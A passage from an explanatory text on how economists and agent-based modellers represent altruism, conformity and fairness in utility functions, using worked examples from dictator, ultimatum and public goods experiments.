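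An ordinary dictator game reveals little about ρ, because giving away £1 always brings the recipient £1. Andreoni and Miller therefore varied the price of giving, which is how many points a dictator loses for each point the recipient gains. They gave 176 economics students a series of tasks such as "Divide 60 tokens", with each token worth one point if kept and two if passed on, so that the price was 0.5. Across the experiment, the price ranged from 0.25 to 4, and each student faced eight or eleven tasks. The experimenters paid out real money for one task, chosen at random.

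The first question was whether any stable preferences could produce the students' choices. Suppose a student picks division A when B is available, then later picks B from a budget that could have paid for A with money left over. No fixed ranking in which more money is better allows both choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this check to longer chains of choices.

Eighteen students broke one of the consistency rules that Andreoni and Miller applied, but only three did so by more than a trivial margin. Over 98% of students therefore behaved as if they had a stable utility function. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random failed it with eight tasks and 95% with eleven. It tests only consistency, so a student who always kept everything would pass.

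Some students fitted one of three simple functions exactly, and Andreoni and Miller assigned the others to whichever of the three was nearest.

| Type | Exact fit | Exact or nearest fit | Passes on, of 60 tokens worth double to the recipient | Passes on, of 60 tokens worth double to the giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 22.7% | 47.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Cares about the worst-off person | 14.2% | 30.4% | 20 | 40 |
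| Cares about the total | 6.2% | 22.4% | 60 | 0 |

People who care about the worst-off person pass on more tokens when each token is worth less to the recipient than to the giver, because the recipient needs more tokens to catch up. People who care about the total payoff pass on fewer in that case. Averaging the two types would hide both patterns, so if every agent in a simulation had the average preferences, none of the agents might behave like a real person.

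Andreoni and Miller also used their estimates to predict behaviour in other games. They predicted that between 6% and 22% of players would cooperate in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, where cooperating helps the other player at one's own expense, and 20% did. Their predictions for public goods games were roughly right for the first round and too high for the last.

Another test showed that not everybody wants others to have more. Thirty-four students saw fixed divisions of points, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for somebody else, and chose how many cents each point was worth, from 0 to 10. With any CES function, more cents are always better. Students chose the maximum 88% of the time, but eight of them (23%) sometimes chose less, mostly when they were behind. One student chose zero, which left both people with nothing, as a refusal does in the ultimatum game.

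### What the share parameter means

Inukai, Shimodaira and Shiozawa (2022), in *Revisiting CES utility functions for distributional preferences*, argue that the two CES parameters do not separate selfishness from concern for equality, although they appear to. When ρ approaches minus infinity, utility depends only on the smaller payoff, and the share parameter a has no effect. A person with a = 0.9 then splits the money as equally as a person with a = 0.5.

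This is a problem when modelling people who keep a fixed, unequal ratio of payoffs whatever the price of giving. Suppose someone always keeps about four pounds for each pound the recipient gets. The ratio hardly responds to price, so ρ has to be very low. At ρ = −9 and a price of 1, a ratio of four to one requires a / (1 − a) = 4^10. The share parameter a is then about 0.999999, which makes a person who gives away a fifth of the money appear almost perfectly selfish.

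Inukai and colleagues found this distortion in data from an earlier experiment in which each person made 50 choices. They changed the formula for negative ρ so that, in the limit, utility depends on the smaller of x/a and y/(1 − a). A share parameter of 0.8 then means a four-to-one ratio of x to y. The table shows their estimates for three people who responded little to price.

| Behaviour | Share parameter, original formula | Share parameter, revised formula |
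|---|---|---|
| Splits almost equally | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Keeps clearly more | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Keeps nearly everything | 1.00 | 0.92 |

These three people had similar curvature but only one wanted equality, even though researchers often read a low ρ as a preference for equality over efficiency. In the revised formula, the share parameter measures the preference for equality and the curvature parameter measures the response to price.

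Neither formula can be used to measure curvature in a selfish person, because when a = 1 the other person's payoff has no effect and every value of ρ predicts the same choices. Nearly half of the students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment were closest to the selfish type, so estimates of how such people respond to the price of giving are based on very little information.

### Weights and targets on the same choices

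*Can We Replicate Real Human Behaviour Using Artificial Neural Networks?* treats self-interest and altruism differently from any of these weights. Suppose the largest possible payoff is 100 and three people choose from two menus. The first person puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's payoff. The second uses Zoë's formula. The third uses the four-part function with targets of 40 for each side (si = al = 0.4) and no concern for conformity or fairness. To bring the other person 20 points, the chooser gives up 5 points on the first menu and 20 on the second.

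| Menu | Self, other | Weight of 0.5 | Zoë's formula | Targets of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 80, 0 | 80 | 0 | −3.20 |
| Cheap | 75, 20 | 85 | 50 | −1.25 |
| Cheap | 70, 40 | 90 | 59 | **0.70** |
| Cheap | 65, 60 | 95 | 63 | 0.65 |
| Cheap | 60, 80 | **100** | **65** | 0.60 |
| Expensive | 80, 0 | **80** | 0 | −3.20 |
| Expensive | 60, 20 | 70 | **43** | −1.40 |
| Expensive | 40, 40 | 60 | 40 | **0.40** |
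| Expensive | 20, 60 | 50 | 28 | −1.80 |
| Expensive | 0, 80 | 40 | 0 | −4.00 |

The person with the fixed weight gives as much as possible when each point given up brings the other person many points, and nothing when it brings few. Zoë also gives less when each point brings the other person less, but she doesn't stop. The person with targets raises the other person's payoff to 40 points on both menus. On the menu where each point given up brings more, this person will not give up another 5 points to bring the other person 20 more, even though both targets would still be met.

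On the expensive menu, the person with targets looks like someone who cares about the worst-off person. With a larger sum, their choices would differ, because the person with targets would stop at 40 while the other would keep sharing equally. When tokens were worth the same to both sides, Andreoni and Miller's students passed on an average of 14.6 tokens out of 60 and 23 out of 100, roughly a quarter each time. A fixed target in points would not produce this increase, but Jäger and Reisinger define targets as shares of the largest possible payoff. The target therefore grows with the sum if the modeller treats each task as a separate system, but stays fixed if the whole experiment is one system.

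### Changing the scale or the starting point

Two changes to payoffs seem as if they should not affect how people share. The first is multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, for instance by paying in pence instead of pounds. Preferences are scale invariant if choices stay the same after this change. The second is adding a fixed amount to a person's payoff in every option, such as income the person receives anyway. Preferences are translation invariant if choices stay the same after this change, even when the amount differs between people.

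The linear sum has both properties, but it predicts all-or-nothing gifts. A curved function cannot have both, because if choices never depend on what each person already has, the rate at which someone exchanges their own money for another's must be the same everywhere, which makes the function linear. The CES function has only scale invariance. For example, suppose Zoë always keeps 70% of her and Yvonne's combined money, so her gift depends on what Yvonne starts with. If Zoë has £100 and Yvonne has nothing, Zoë gives £30. If the experimenter first moves £20 from Zoë to Yvonne, Zoë gives £10, and they still end up with £70 and £30.

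Real dictators reduce their gifts by less than the amount moved. Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2022), in *Fairness-based Altruism*, list this among several findings that a CES function cannot explain. Capraro and colleagues describe another, from a 2007 experiment by John List. Dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. List then let other dictators either give up to $5 or take $1 from the recipient. Only 20% took the $1, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice became giving nothing. Adding an option that a person does not use should not reverse their preference for giving $2.50 over giving nothing.

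Breitmoser and Vorjohann base their solution on evidence that people tend to look at a decision by itself and ignore income from elsewhere, which is called narrow bracketing. They let preferences depend on the context, including the least each person can end up with and what happens by default. They require choices to stay the same when background income changes the context and when payoffs are rescaled.

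These and some more technical assumptions imply a utility function that is a weighted sum of each person's well-being. A person's well-being depends on how far their payoff is above or below a reference point. As in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choices, each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, but a loss matters more than an equal gain. When background income rises, the reference point rises with it, so the gap between payoff and reference point stays the same. When all payoffs double, so do the reference points and the gaps, and the ranking of options does not change.

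This function can account for List's result because a dictator gives more when the recipient's reference point is higher, and that point can fall when the rules allow the recipient to end up with less. The diminishing effect of losses also explains why dictators who take anything tend to take as much as they can. Once the recipient is well below the reference point, taking another dollar adds little to the dictator's discomfort.

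Breitmoser and Vorjohann tested their function on about 6,500 decisions by 981 people in nine experiments. It outperformed the CES function at predicting choices in experiments not used for fitting. Adding envy and guilt to the CES function, or a pleasure in giving and a dislike of taking, did not similarly improve its predictions. In all nine experiments, one person divided money without risk or strategy, so the test does not cover responders in the ultimatum game or players in a public goods game. The function also needs a reference point for every person in every context.

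The four-part function is scale invariant if the largest possible payoff grows in proportion to all the others, because it uses only shares, ratios and the Gini coefficient. It is not translation invariant, so adding the same amount to every payoff can change the result. For example, someone with a self-interest target of 0.6 who has 20 points out of a possible 40 falls short of the target. If everybody also receives a participation fee of 10 points, that person has 30 out of a possible 50 and meets it. The modeller has to decide whether to count the fee, and that decision can change the predicted choice.

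## Conformity: similar payoffs or similar behaviour

In the four-part function, a conformist wants a payoff close to the average of other people's payoffs. Most researchers instead use "conformist" to mean someone who does what other people do or approve of.

Both kinds of conformist behave alike in an ordinary public goods game. Every player has the same endowment and gets the same amount back from the fund, so a player who gives 5 units less than the others ends up 5 units ahead of them, and can match their payoff only by matching their contribution. Jäger and Reisinger used a conformity target of 0.8 to represent conditional cooperators, people who give more as others give more, but copying others' contributions would produce a similar pattern.

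Copying and payoff matching lead to different choices when players start with different amounts. Suppose Dana has 40 units and three other players have 20 each. The others give 10 each, and the marginal return is 0.4.

| What Dana does | She gives | Her payoff | Payoff of each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the amount | 10 | 46 | 26 |
| Copies the share of the endowment | 20 | 40 | 30 |
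| Gives just enough to meet a conformity target of 0.8 | 22.3 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| Matches the others' payoff | 30 | 34 | 34 |

### Ratios and differences

The table shows the conformity penalty for an agent with a target of 0.8. The penalty depends only on the smaller payoff divided by the larger.

| Own payoff | Others' average | Gap | Smaller ÷ larger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 3 |
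| 110 | 120 | 10 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| −10 | 20 | 30 | −0.5 | 13 |
| −10 | 5 | 15 | −2 | 28 |
| −20 | −10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| −100 | −10 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

In the first two rows the gap is the same, but the penalty disappears once everybody has 100 more. As with the self-interest target, the result depends on where the modeller sets zero. A gap of £10 can matter a lot if payoffs include only earnings from the game, but if they also include £10,000 of savings for each person, the ratio is about 0.999 and the conformity term has no effect.

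The other rows cover payoffs of zero and below. When one payoff is zero, the penalty is the same whether the other is 1 or 100. When one is negative and the other positive, the penalty can grow as they get closer together, from 13 for −10 and 20 to 28 for −10 and 5. When both are negative, there is no penalty however far apart they are. Negative payoffs are not unusual. In Jäger's segregation model, for example, an agent with three neighbours from its own group and five from the other has a payoff of −2.

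The difference between payoffs of 10 and 20, by contrast, stays at 10 when everybody receives another 100, and it still makes sense when payoffs are negative, but it becomes 1,000 if the modeller switches from pounds to pence. Dividing the difference by the range of possible payoffs would solve both problems. In a game with payoffs from 0 to 40, a difference of 10 would count as 0.25, even if all payoffs rose by 100. To calculate the range, the modeller would need to know the worst possible payoff as well as the best.

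Some people probably mind a £10 gap more when they have £10 than when they have £110. A ratio can describe this preference, but only if the modeller measures money from the same starting point as they do.

### Penalties for acting differently

Models of behavioural conformity compare actions, so the zero point of payoffs does not matter. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, review many of them and distinguish between what people see others do, what they think others approve of and what they themselves think is right. A common formula for the first of these subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the average action:

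utility = own payoff − b × (own action − others' average action)²

The parameter b measures how much the person dislikes standing out. In a public goods game with marginal return α, each unit contributed costs the player 1 − α. The best contribution is therefore

others' average contribution − (1 − α) / (2b)

or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.4 and b = 0.1, a player gives 3 units less than the average. With b = 0.01, the player would have to be 30 units below the average, which is impossible with an endowment of 20, so this player always gives nothing. One formula thus produces both conditional cooperators who slightly undercut the others and free riders.

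The formula also applies when nobody compares payoffs. Gavrilets and colleagues describe a model by Ofer Azar of how long academics take to review papers for journals. Suppose a reviewer would like to take 4 weeks but the usual time is 12. If they give both equal weight, they compromise on 8 weeks. In a model by William Brock and Steven Durlauf, scientists choose between two theories and dislike disagreeing with their colleagues, so the whole community can settle on the theory with less evidence.

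Approval differs because it depends on what others believe as well as what they do. In George Akerlof's model, a person who breaks a norm loses reputation in proportion to the share of people who believe in it. Suppose obeying the norm lowers a person's utility by 2, and the greatest possible loss of reputation lowers it by 3. Someone who does not believe in the norm obeys it if more than two thirds of people believe in it. If only 40% believe in it but everyone thinks that 70% do, the norm survives.

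In Raúl López-Pérez's model, breaking a norm lowers a player's utility by an amount that depends on how many others follow it. In the four-player game described earlier, a player who gives everything forgoes 12 units. If breaking the norm of giving would lower the player's utility by 20 when everyone else follows it, the player gives only if more than 60% of the others do, which means at least two of the three.

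Sontuoso (2014), in *A Dynamic Model of Belief-Dependent Conformity to Social Norms*, objects that López-Pérez leaves out expectations. In Sontuoso's model, people follow a rule if they know of it, believe that others will follow it, believe that others expect them to follow it too, and would feel bad enough about breaking it to outweigh the gain. A modeller would have to specify all of these beliefs for every agent. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber take a more practical approach. They ask a separate group of people to rate how socially appropriate each action is, and pay raters whose answers match the most common one. The utility function then combines the person's own payoff with the average rating, weighted by how much the person cares about norms.

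All these formulas reduce the motive for following a norm to one number. Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, distinguishes obeying a norm because of rewards and punishments from obeying it because it seems binding. Anderson argues that the first depends on the second, because punishing people is a burden that a selfish person would leave to others. A penalty of 20 could represent either motive, but someone who obeys only from fear of punishment should stop when nobody is watching.

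### Esteem and rigid standards

*A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) explains conformity by people's concern for esteem. Others cannot see a person's taste, so they infer it from the person's behaviour and grant esteem accordingly. Utility is the person's enjoyment of the action plus a weight times this esteem. Many people with different tastes choose exactly the same action, but only if the weight is large enough.

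When many people follow a standard, an observer who sees someone follow it learns only that the person belongs to a large and mixed group. Someone who departs slightly from the standard reveals a taste outside that group, so they can lose far more esteem than the size of the departure would suggest.

Gavrilets and colleagues simplify Bernheim's model to two squared penalties, one for distance from the person's own taste and one for distance from the most admired action. This loses the rigid standard. If the admired action is 1 and esteem has three times the weight of taste, two people with tastes of 0.2 and 0.8 choose 0.80 and 0.95. A larger weight would bring them closer together, but they would never choose the same action. To get a rigid standard, a modeller has to include what agents infer about each other.

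### Imitation by people who want to be ahead

People may also imitate each other without any wish to be similar. Clark and Oswald (1998), in *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings*, assume that everyone wants to do more of something than other people:

utility = s × v(a − a*) + (1 − s) × u(a) − c(a)

Here a is the person's own action and a* is the average action of others. The function v is the value of being ahead, u is the direct benefit of the action and c is its cost. The parameter s, between 0 and 1, is the weight on relative standing.

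Suppose Dana works as many hours as her colleagues, who then start working five hours more. Whether she also works longer depends on whether an extra hour is worth more to her now that she is behind. If v is concave, meaning that each further step up adds less than the one before, an extra hour is worth more and she works longer. If v is linear, it is worth the same and she keeps her hours the same. If v is convex, meaning that each step adds more than the one before, an extra hour is worth less and she works fewer hours.

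Dana wants to outdo her colleagues in all three cases, but the curvature of v determines whether a concern for standing leads to imitation.

Clark and Oswald also consider people who care about the ratio a/a* instead of the difference. Concavity alone is then not enough for imitation. Imitation depends on the elasticity of v's slope, which is the percentage by which the value of a further gain falls when the ratio rises by 1%. People imitate others if this elasticity is above one and do the opposite if it is below one.

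In the table, each person has a concave v, no direct benefit from the action and a constant cost per unit, chosen so that they all do 10 units when others do 10.

| Value of being ahead | Elasticity | Cost per unit | Choice when others do 10 | Choice when others do 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(a/a*) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 5 |
| ln(a/a*) | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| −a*/a | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 14.1 |

If the person in the first row cared about the difference and had the utility √(a − a*), they would keep a fixed lead and match any increase by others unit for unit. The choice between a ratio and a difference can therefore determine whether a person imitates others or does the opposite.

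When some people imitate and others do the opposite, fashions come and go. Clark and Oswald simulate leaders who cut back on whatever followers take up. In one example, a good becomes 10% more attractive to everyone, but total consumption falls from 4.73 to 4.66 because the leaders reduce their consumption by more than the followers increase theirs.

Imitation alone is therefore not enough to infer that people want to be similar. The four-part function cannot describe a wish to be ahead, so a modeller who used it for status-seekers would have to treat their imitation as conformity. The model would then wrongly predict that they would turn down a large lead even if they gave up nothing to get it.

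### Separating copying from reciprocity

People give more when others give more, and economists usually explain this by reciprocity, the wish to return a benefit. Bardsley and Sausgruber point out in *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society* that copying would have the same effect. One difference is that a person who copies would give to a fund that benefits nobody if enough others did, while a person who reciprocates would not. But such a fund would not distinguish copying from payoff matching, because if the others have each thrown away 10 units, someone who wants the same payoff has to throw away 10 as well.

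In *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision* (2005), Bardsley and Sausgruber therefore showed half of their groups the contributions of another group, which had no effect on their own earnings. They ran the experiment in Amsterdam with 156 people in groups of six. Each player had ten tokens worth €0.70 each, and each token put in the fund returned half a token to every member of the player's group.

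Each person faced 13 situations, one real and 12 invented by the experimenters. Players knew this but didn't know which situation was real, so it made sense to treat each one as if it counted. In six of the invented situations, the player decided last, after seeing what everybody else had given, and four of these tested for copying. The table shows the average gifts in those four, taken from an early draft of the study. The last two columns follow from the rules of the game.

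| Own group gives | Other group gives | Average gift (tokens) | Player's payoff if they give nothing | Other group's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Little | 2.45 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| Little | Nearly everything | 2.77 | 12.0 | 27.7 |
| Nearly everything | Little | 3.97 | 32.5 | 11.0 |
| Nearly everything | Nearly everything | 4.83 | 32.5 | 27.7 |

When the other group gave nearly everything instead of little, players gave 0.32 tokens more if their own group gave little, and 0.86 more if their own group gave a lot. The average effect was 0.59 tokens, about a third of the 1.79-token effect of their own group's behaviour. Reciprocity cannot explain the other group's effect, because that group did nothing for the players.

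A wish for similar payoffs cannot explain it either. In the second row, the other group is much richer than the player, so someone who wanted a payoff like theirs would keep every token. In the third row, the other group is much poorer, so the same person would have a reason to give more. As Bardsley and Sausgruber note, a dislike of inequality between the groups would lead players to do the opposite of copying, but they moved towards it. However, players may not have compared their earnings with the other group's at all, so this does not rule out payoff comparisons within a group.

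The evidence for copying is fairly weak. If reciprocity were the only motive, a difference this large would occur about 5% of the time (p = 0.049). A regression on a wider set of decisions found no significant effect of the other group. Two earlier experiments had found little or no copying. Bardsley and Sausgruber suggest that people in those experiments saw too little of what others did, only one person's choice or an average.

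Katuščák and Miklánek, in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, separated more motives by varying how others' contributions came about. They attribute about a quarter of conditional cooperation to a dislike of unequal payoffs and a tenth to conformity, and find little role for reciprocity. They attribute the remaining two thirds to other factors, such as confusion and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. By these estimates, the dislike of unequal payoffs matters more than conformity, but both matter less than the raw pattern of contributions suggests.

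It is also unclear whether people respond only to the average, as both the four-part function and the squared penalty assume. Bardsley and Sausgruber compared two situations in which others gave the same amount on average, only one of which included a free rider, and found no significant difference. But in *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, people gave less when others' contributions varied more around the same average.

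### Estimating several motives together

*Disentangling material, social, and cognitive determinants of human behavior and beliefs* (Tverskoi, Guido and colleagues) estimated the influence of payoffs, peers and norms in a single experiment. Players in Spain extracted resources from a common pool, where each unit yields less as the group extracts more. In a group of six, selfish players extract 71% more than is best for the group. The experiment ran one round a day for 35 days, and the researchers assigned the 150 participants in each treatment to new groups every day.

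Before choosing, players stated what they thought was the right amount, what they expected others to take and what they expected others to think was right. The model treats a player's choice as a weighted average of these three amounts and the amount that would earn the player most. (In some treatments, a message recommending an amount is also included.)

For example, suppose a player would earn most by taking 17 units, thinks 7 is right, expects others to take 10 and expects them to think 8 is right. With made-up weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the model predicts 1.7 + 2.8 + 3.0 + 1.6 = 9.1 units.

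Personal norms and the expected behaviour of others had the most influence, while earnings and the expected opinions of others had less. Messages urging restraint made people rely less on their own norms and more on what they expected others to do. The strength of conformity therefore changed with the situation, which is hard to reconcile with a function that treats it as fixed for each person.

In *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024) compared these results with a similar experiment in China and two experiments with a different game, in which players risk losing everything unless the group contributes enough to prevent a disaster. Earnings had the smallest weight overall and personal norms tended to have the largest, with both kinds of expectation in between.

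The only payoff the model includes is the player's own earnings, so someone who takes 7 units to leave more for others appears to be following a personal norm. The weight on personal norms, which is the largest, therefore includes altruism and fairness, and these weights do not show that people care little about payoffs in general. Asking people what is right just before they choose might also make them act on it, although the order of questions made no significant difference in one disaster game experiment.

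Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that the pull of conformity also depends on the behaviour in question. La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano (2026), in *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities*, studied female genital cutting, child marriage and polygyny using household surveys from Sierra Leone (2008–2019) and Nigeria (2003–2024). In their model, the utility of following a norm is

intrinsic value + s × share of people who follow it + individual variation

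where s measures the return to conformity and can differ between norms. For people who follow two norms, the model includes a further term for how well the two go together, and the return to conformity can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate returns.

To separate these influences, La Ferrara and colleagues used legal bans on child marriage, assuming that a ban directly changes the appeal of child marriage but not of the other practices. In Sierra Leone, the return to conformity was much larger for genital cutting than for child marriage. Cutting there is part of initiation into a secret society, and initiation often leads to early marriage. The two practices strongly reinforce each other. In their simulations, making cutting less attractive in itself greatly reduced both practices, while making child marriage less attractive had much less effect. The link was weaker in Nigeria,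 where girls are cut at a much younger age.

The estimates do not show why people conform, because La Ferrara and colleagues find that a penalty for deviating and a reward for fitting in lead to the same choices in their model. Each survey round also covers different people, so the surveys cannot show whether someone who conforms in one matter also conforms in others.

### One parameter or two

A single conformity parameter can represent a preference for both similar payoffs and similar behaviour only if all agents start from the same position and their actions affect their payoffs in the same way. The standard public goods game meets these conditions, but many systems that agent-based modellers study do not. When a neighbouring group gives generously and becomes rich, copying its behaviour means giving more while matching its payoff means giving less, so no positive value of one parameter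 can produce both responses.

Jäger and Reisinger left actions out of their function because actions differ from one system to another, but a modeller can still include them whenever agents choose from the same list of options. The modeller can calculate the share of others who chose each option and add that share to the utility function with its own weight. For amounts of money or effort, where few people choose the same number, the modeller could use the squared distance from the average instead. The findings from Sierra Leone suggest that the weight would have to vary between behaviours, so the modeller would need to estimate it again for each new system.

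The existing conformity term would then be easier to interpret as a dislike of unequal payoffs, which Jäger and Reisinger's fairness term also measures. With two people, the two terms measure the same thing. If r is the smaller payoff divided by the larger, the Gini coefficient is (1 − r) / (2 × (1 + r)), so each can be calculated from the other. For example, payoffs of 10 and 20 give a ratio of 0.5 and a Gini coefficient of 0.17. In that case, conformity and fairness differ only in how they enter the formula, one as a target and the other as a weight.

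## Fairness: unequal payoffs between people and across a group

In a pair, the gap between the two people is the same thing as inequality in the group. In a larger group, Dana can have exactly the average payoff while one of her colleagues is rich and another is poor. Her conformity cost is then zero, but the group's Gini coefficient is above zero. Economists' models of fairness make different predictions about whether someone in her position would mind this inequality.

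### Envy and guilt

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that people compare their payoff with each other person's in turn, and dislike both having less and having more:

utility = own payoff − envy × average shortfall − guilt × average lead

To get the average shortfall, we add up how far each richer person is ahead and divide by the number of other people, n − 1. For the average lead, we add up how far each poorer person is behind and divide by the same number. Suppose Dana has 20 points and three others have 30, 20 and 5. Her average shortfall is 10/3 and her average lead is 15/3, so with envy of 0.6 and guilt of 0.3 her utility is 20 − 2 − 1.5 = 16.5. This kind of inequality aversion is self-centred, because Dana cares only about how each person's payoff differs from her own.

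Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than envy. In a pair, the person who is ahead will give the other £1 if their guilt is above 0.5, because the transfer narrows the gap by £2. If their guilt were above 1, they would throw away £1 to narrow the gap by £1, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on envy. A person who is behind and has an envy of 4 would pay £1 to make the other person lose slightly more than £1.25.

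Envy can explain refusals in the ultimatum game. If a proposer offers £2 out of £10, accepting leaves the responder £6 behind and gives a utility of 2 − 6 × envy, while refusing gives 0. The responder therefore refuses if envy is above 1/3. In general, the smallest share that a responder accepts is

envy / (1 + 2 × envy)

which approaches one half as envy grows. Responders always accept more than half, whatever their guilt, because they could only remove their lead by destroying the whole sum.

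Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) recount in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* that Fehr and Schmidt chose a mix of people to match the results of earlier ultimatum experiments.

| Envy | Share of people | Smallest offer accepted, out of £10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Any |
| 0.5 | 30% | £2.50 |
| 1 | 30% | £3.33 |
| 4 | 10% | £4.44 |

In the same mix, 30% of people have no guilt, 30% have guilt of 0.25 and 40% have guilt of 0.6. If proposers know the mix but not their responder's envy, a proposer without guilt does best to offer £3.33, which nine in ten responders accept, and earns £6.00 on average. Every responder would accept £4.44, but that would leave the proposer only £5.56. Proposers with guilt of 0.25 narrowly prefer to offer £4.44, and those with guilt of 0.6 split the money equally.

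The average offer is then 43%, close to the 40.4% in Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis. But offers are refused only when a proposer without guilt meets one of the most envious responders, so the refusal rate is 3%, compared with 16.2% in the data. Real proposers have to guess what responders will accept, and wrong guesses may explain some of the difference.

The formula fits the dictator game less well. It predicts that a dictator with guilt below 0.5 keeps everything and one with guilt above 0.5 gives exactly half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some dictators' gifts suggest the dislike of being ahead is not proportional to the gap in payoffs.

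### Fair-minded people in a market

People who would refuse £2 in an ultimatum game often accept very unequal deals in markets. Alvin Roth and colleagues showed this in four countries by letting nine proposers compete for one responder. The responder could accept or refuse only the highest offer, and the losing proposers got nothing. Within about six rounds, offers reached the level we would expect from selfish players, at which the responder gets everything.

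Fehr and Schmidt prove that their function predicts this outcome for any values of envy and guilt. A proposer who loses gets nothing and still earns less than the responder, so each proposer gains by bidding slightly more than the others. No single proposer can make the outcome equal, so a dislike of inequality gives none of them a reason to bid less.

A dislike of inequality across the whole group can lead to a different result. Suppose all nine proposers have the maximum fairness value in the four-part function (fa = 1) and no targets. If each offers half, the winner and the responder end up with half each and the Gini coefficient is 0.8. A higher winning offer would raise the coefficient, up to 0.9 when the responder gets everything, so nobody outbids the others. But two selfish proposers would be enough to push the offers up, so Roth's result does not rule out people who dislike inequality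 across the group.

Group size also affects giving. Suppose the person who is ahead of everyone in a group of n gives £1 to one other member. The giver's lead over the recipient falls by £2 and the lead over each of the others falls by £1, so the average lead falls by n/(n − 1) pounds. The gift is worthwhile only if guilt is above (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 in a pair, 0.67 in a group of three and 0.9 in a group of ten. Agents in a large simulation would therefore hardly ever give to individuals if they compared themselves with everybody. The modeller has to decide whom each agent compares itself with, a question that Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, call important and unsolved.

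### One's share of the total

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a different model of inequality aversion in 2000, in which utility depends on a person's own payoff and their share of the group's total. For any given payoff, utility is highest when the share is 1/n. If the total is zero, the share counts as 1/n, which settles the case of zero payoffs that Jäger and Reisinger left open. Capraro and Perc point out that Bolton and Ockenfels did not specify a formula for groups of more than two. A modeller therefore has to choose one.

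The two models of inequality aversion disagree about a person who has the average payoff while others are unequal. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin offered people a choice between two such outcomes:

| | Chooser | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 575 | 575 | 575 |
| Unequal | 600 | 900 | 300 |

The chooser has a third of the total either way, so Bolton and Ockenfels's model predicts that everyone takes the extra 25. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the unequal outcome has a utility of 600 − 150 × (envy + guilt), so the chooser prefers equality if envy and guilt add up to more than 1/6. According to Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey, 54% chose equality in the experiment. The other 46% may have been selfish, since a selfish person would also take the extra 25.

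The conformity term in the four-part function works like Bolton and Ockenfels's share because it compares the chooser only with the others' average. The term is zero in both outcomes. The Gini coefficient is 0 in the equal outcome and 0.22 in the unequal one, so a person without targets chooses equality if fa is above 1/9.

A punishment experiment by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher also counts against the share model. One player had a sum of money and could give some to a second player, who had nothing. A third player had half as much as the first and could pay to take money away from the first player, who lost three units for each unit spent. The third player already had a third of the total, so the share model predicts no punishment, but about 60% punished. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, punishing a player who gave nothing is worthwhile if envy plus half of guilt is above 1.

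Colin Camerer noticed another problem, which appears if refusing in the ultimatum game reduces both payoffs to a tenth of the proposal instead of to nothing. Refusing £2 out of £10 then leaves the proposer with £0.80 and the responder with £0.20. Their shares are unchanged, so the share model predicts that nobody refuses. The four-part function predicts the same, because both payoffs fall while their ratio and the Gini coefficient stay the same. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder whose envy is above 1/3 still refuses, because refusing reduces the gap from £6 to £0.60.

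One experiment suggests that people do not always act on inequality between others. Werner Güth and Eric van Damme added a passive third person to the ultimatum game. Proposers gave this person little or nothing, and no refusal was clearly due to that. Suppose the proposer and responder each get half of the money. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the responder always accepts, because refusing would mean losing their whole payoff to remove their lead over the third person. The four-part function uses the Gini coefficient, which is 1/3 if the responder accepts. If we count three payoffs of zero as equal, a responder without targets refuses when fa is above 0.6. The lack of such refusals is evidence against giving many agents high fairness values.

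### Equality, the total and the worst-off

People who choose an equal division may want equality, but they may also want to help the poorest person. Charness and Rabin (2002) built a utility function around this second motive, combined with a wish for a large total:

U = (1 − γ) × own payoff + γ × [δ × smallest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

The parameter γ is the weight on the group relative to oneself, and δ is the weight on the worst-off person relative to the total. The function never falls when a payoff rises, so it cannot explain why people refuse offers in the ultimatum game. Charness and Rabin therefore added a separate term for reciprocity.

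To separate these motives, Engelmann and Strobel (2004, *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*) asked economics students in Berlin to choose among three divisions of money. Each student chose as if they were person 2, knowing that the experimenters would assign the real roles later. In the six games below, person 2 receives the same payoff in every division, so a selfish student has no reason to prefer one. Division A always has the highest total. Thirty students played each game. Payoffs are in German marks, in the order person 1, person 2, person 3, and the Gini column is calculated from them.

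| Game | A | B | C | Fehr–Schmidt | Bolton–Ockenfels | Best for the worst-off | Lowest Gini | Chose A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fx | 17, 10, 9 | 18, 10, 5 | 19, 10, 1 | A | C | A | A | 87%, 7%, 7% |
| Ex | 21, 12, 3 | 17, 12, 4 | 13, 12, 5 | C | A | C | C | 40%, 17%, 43% |
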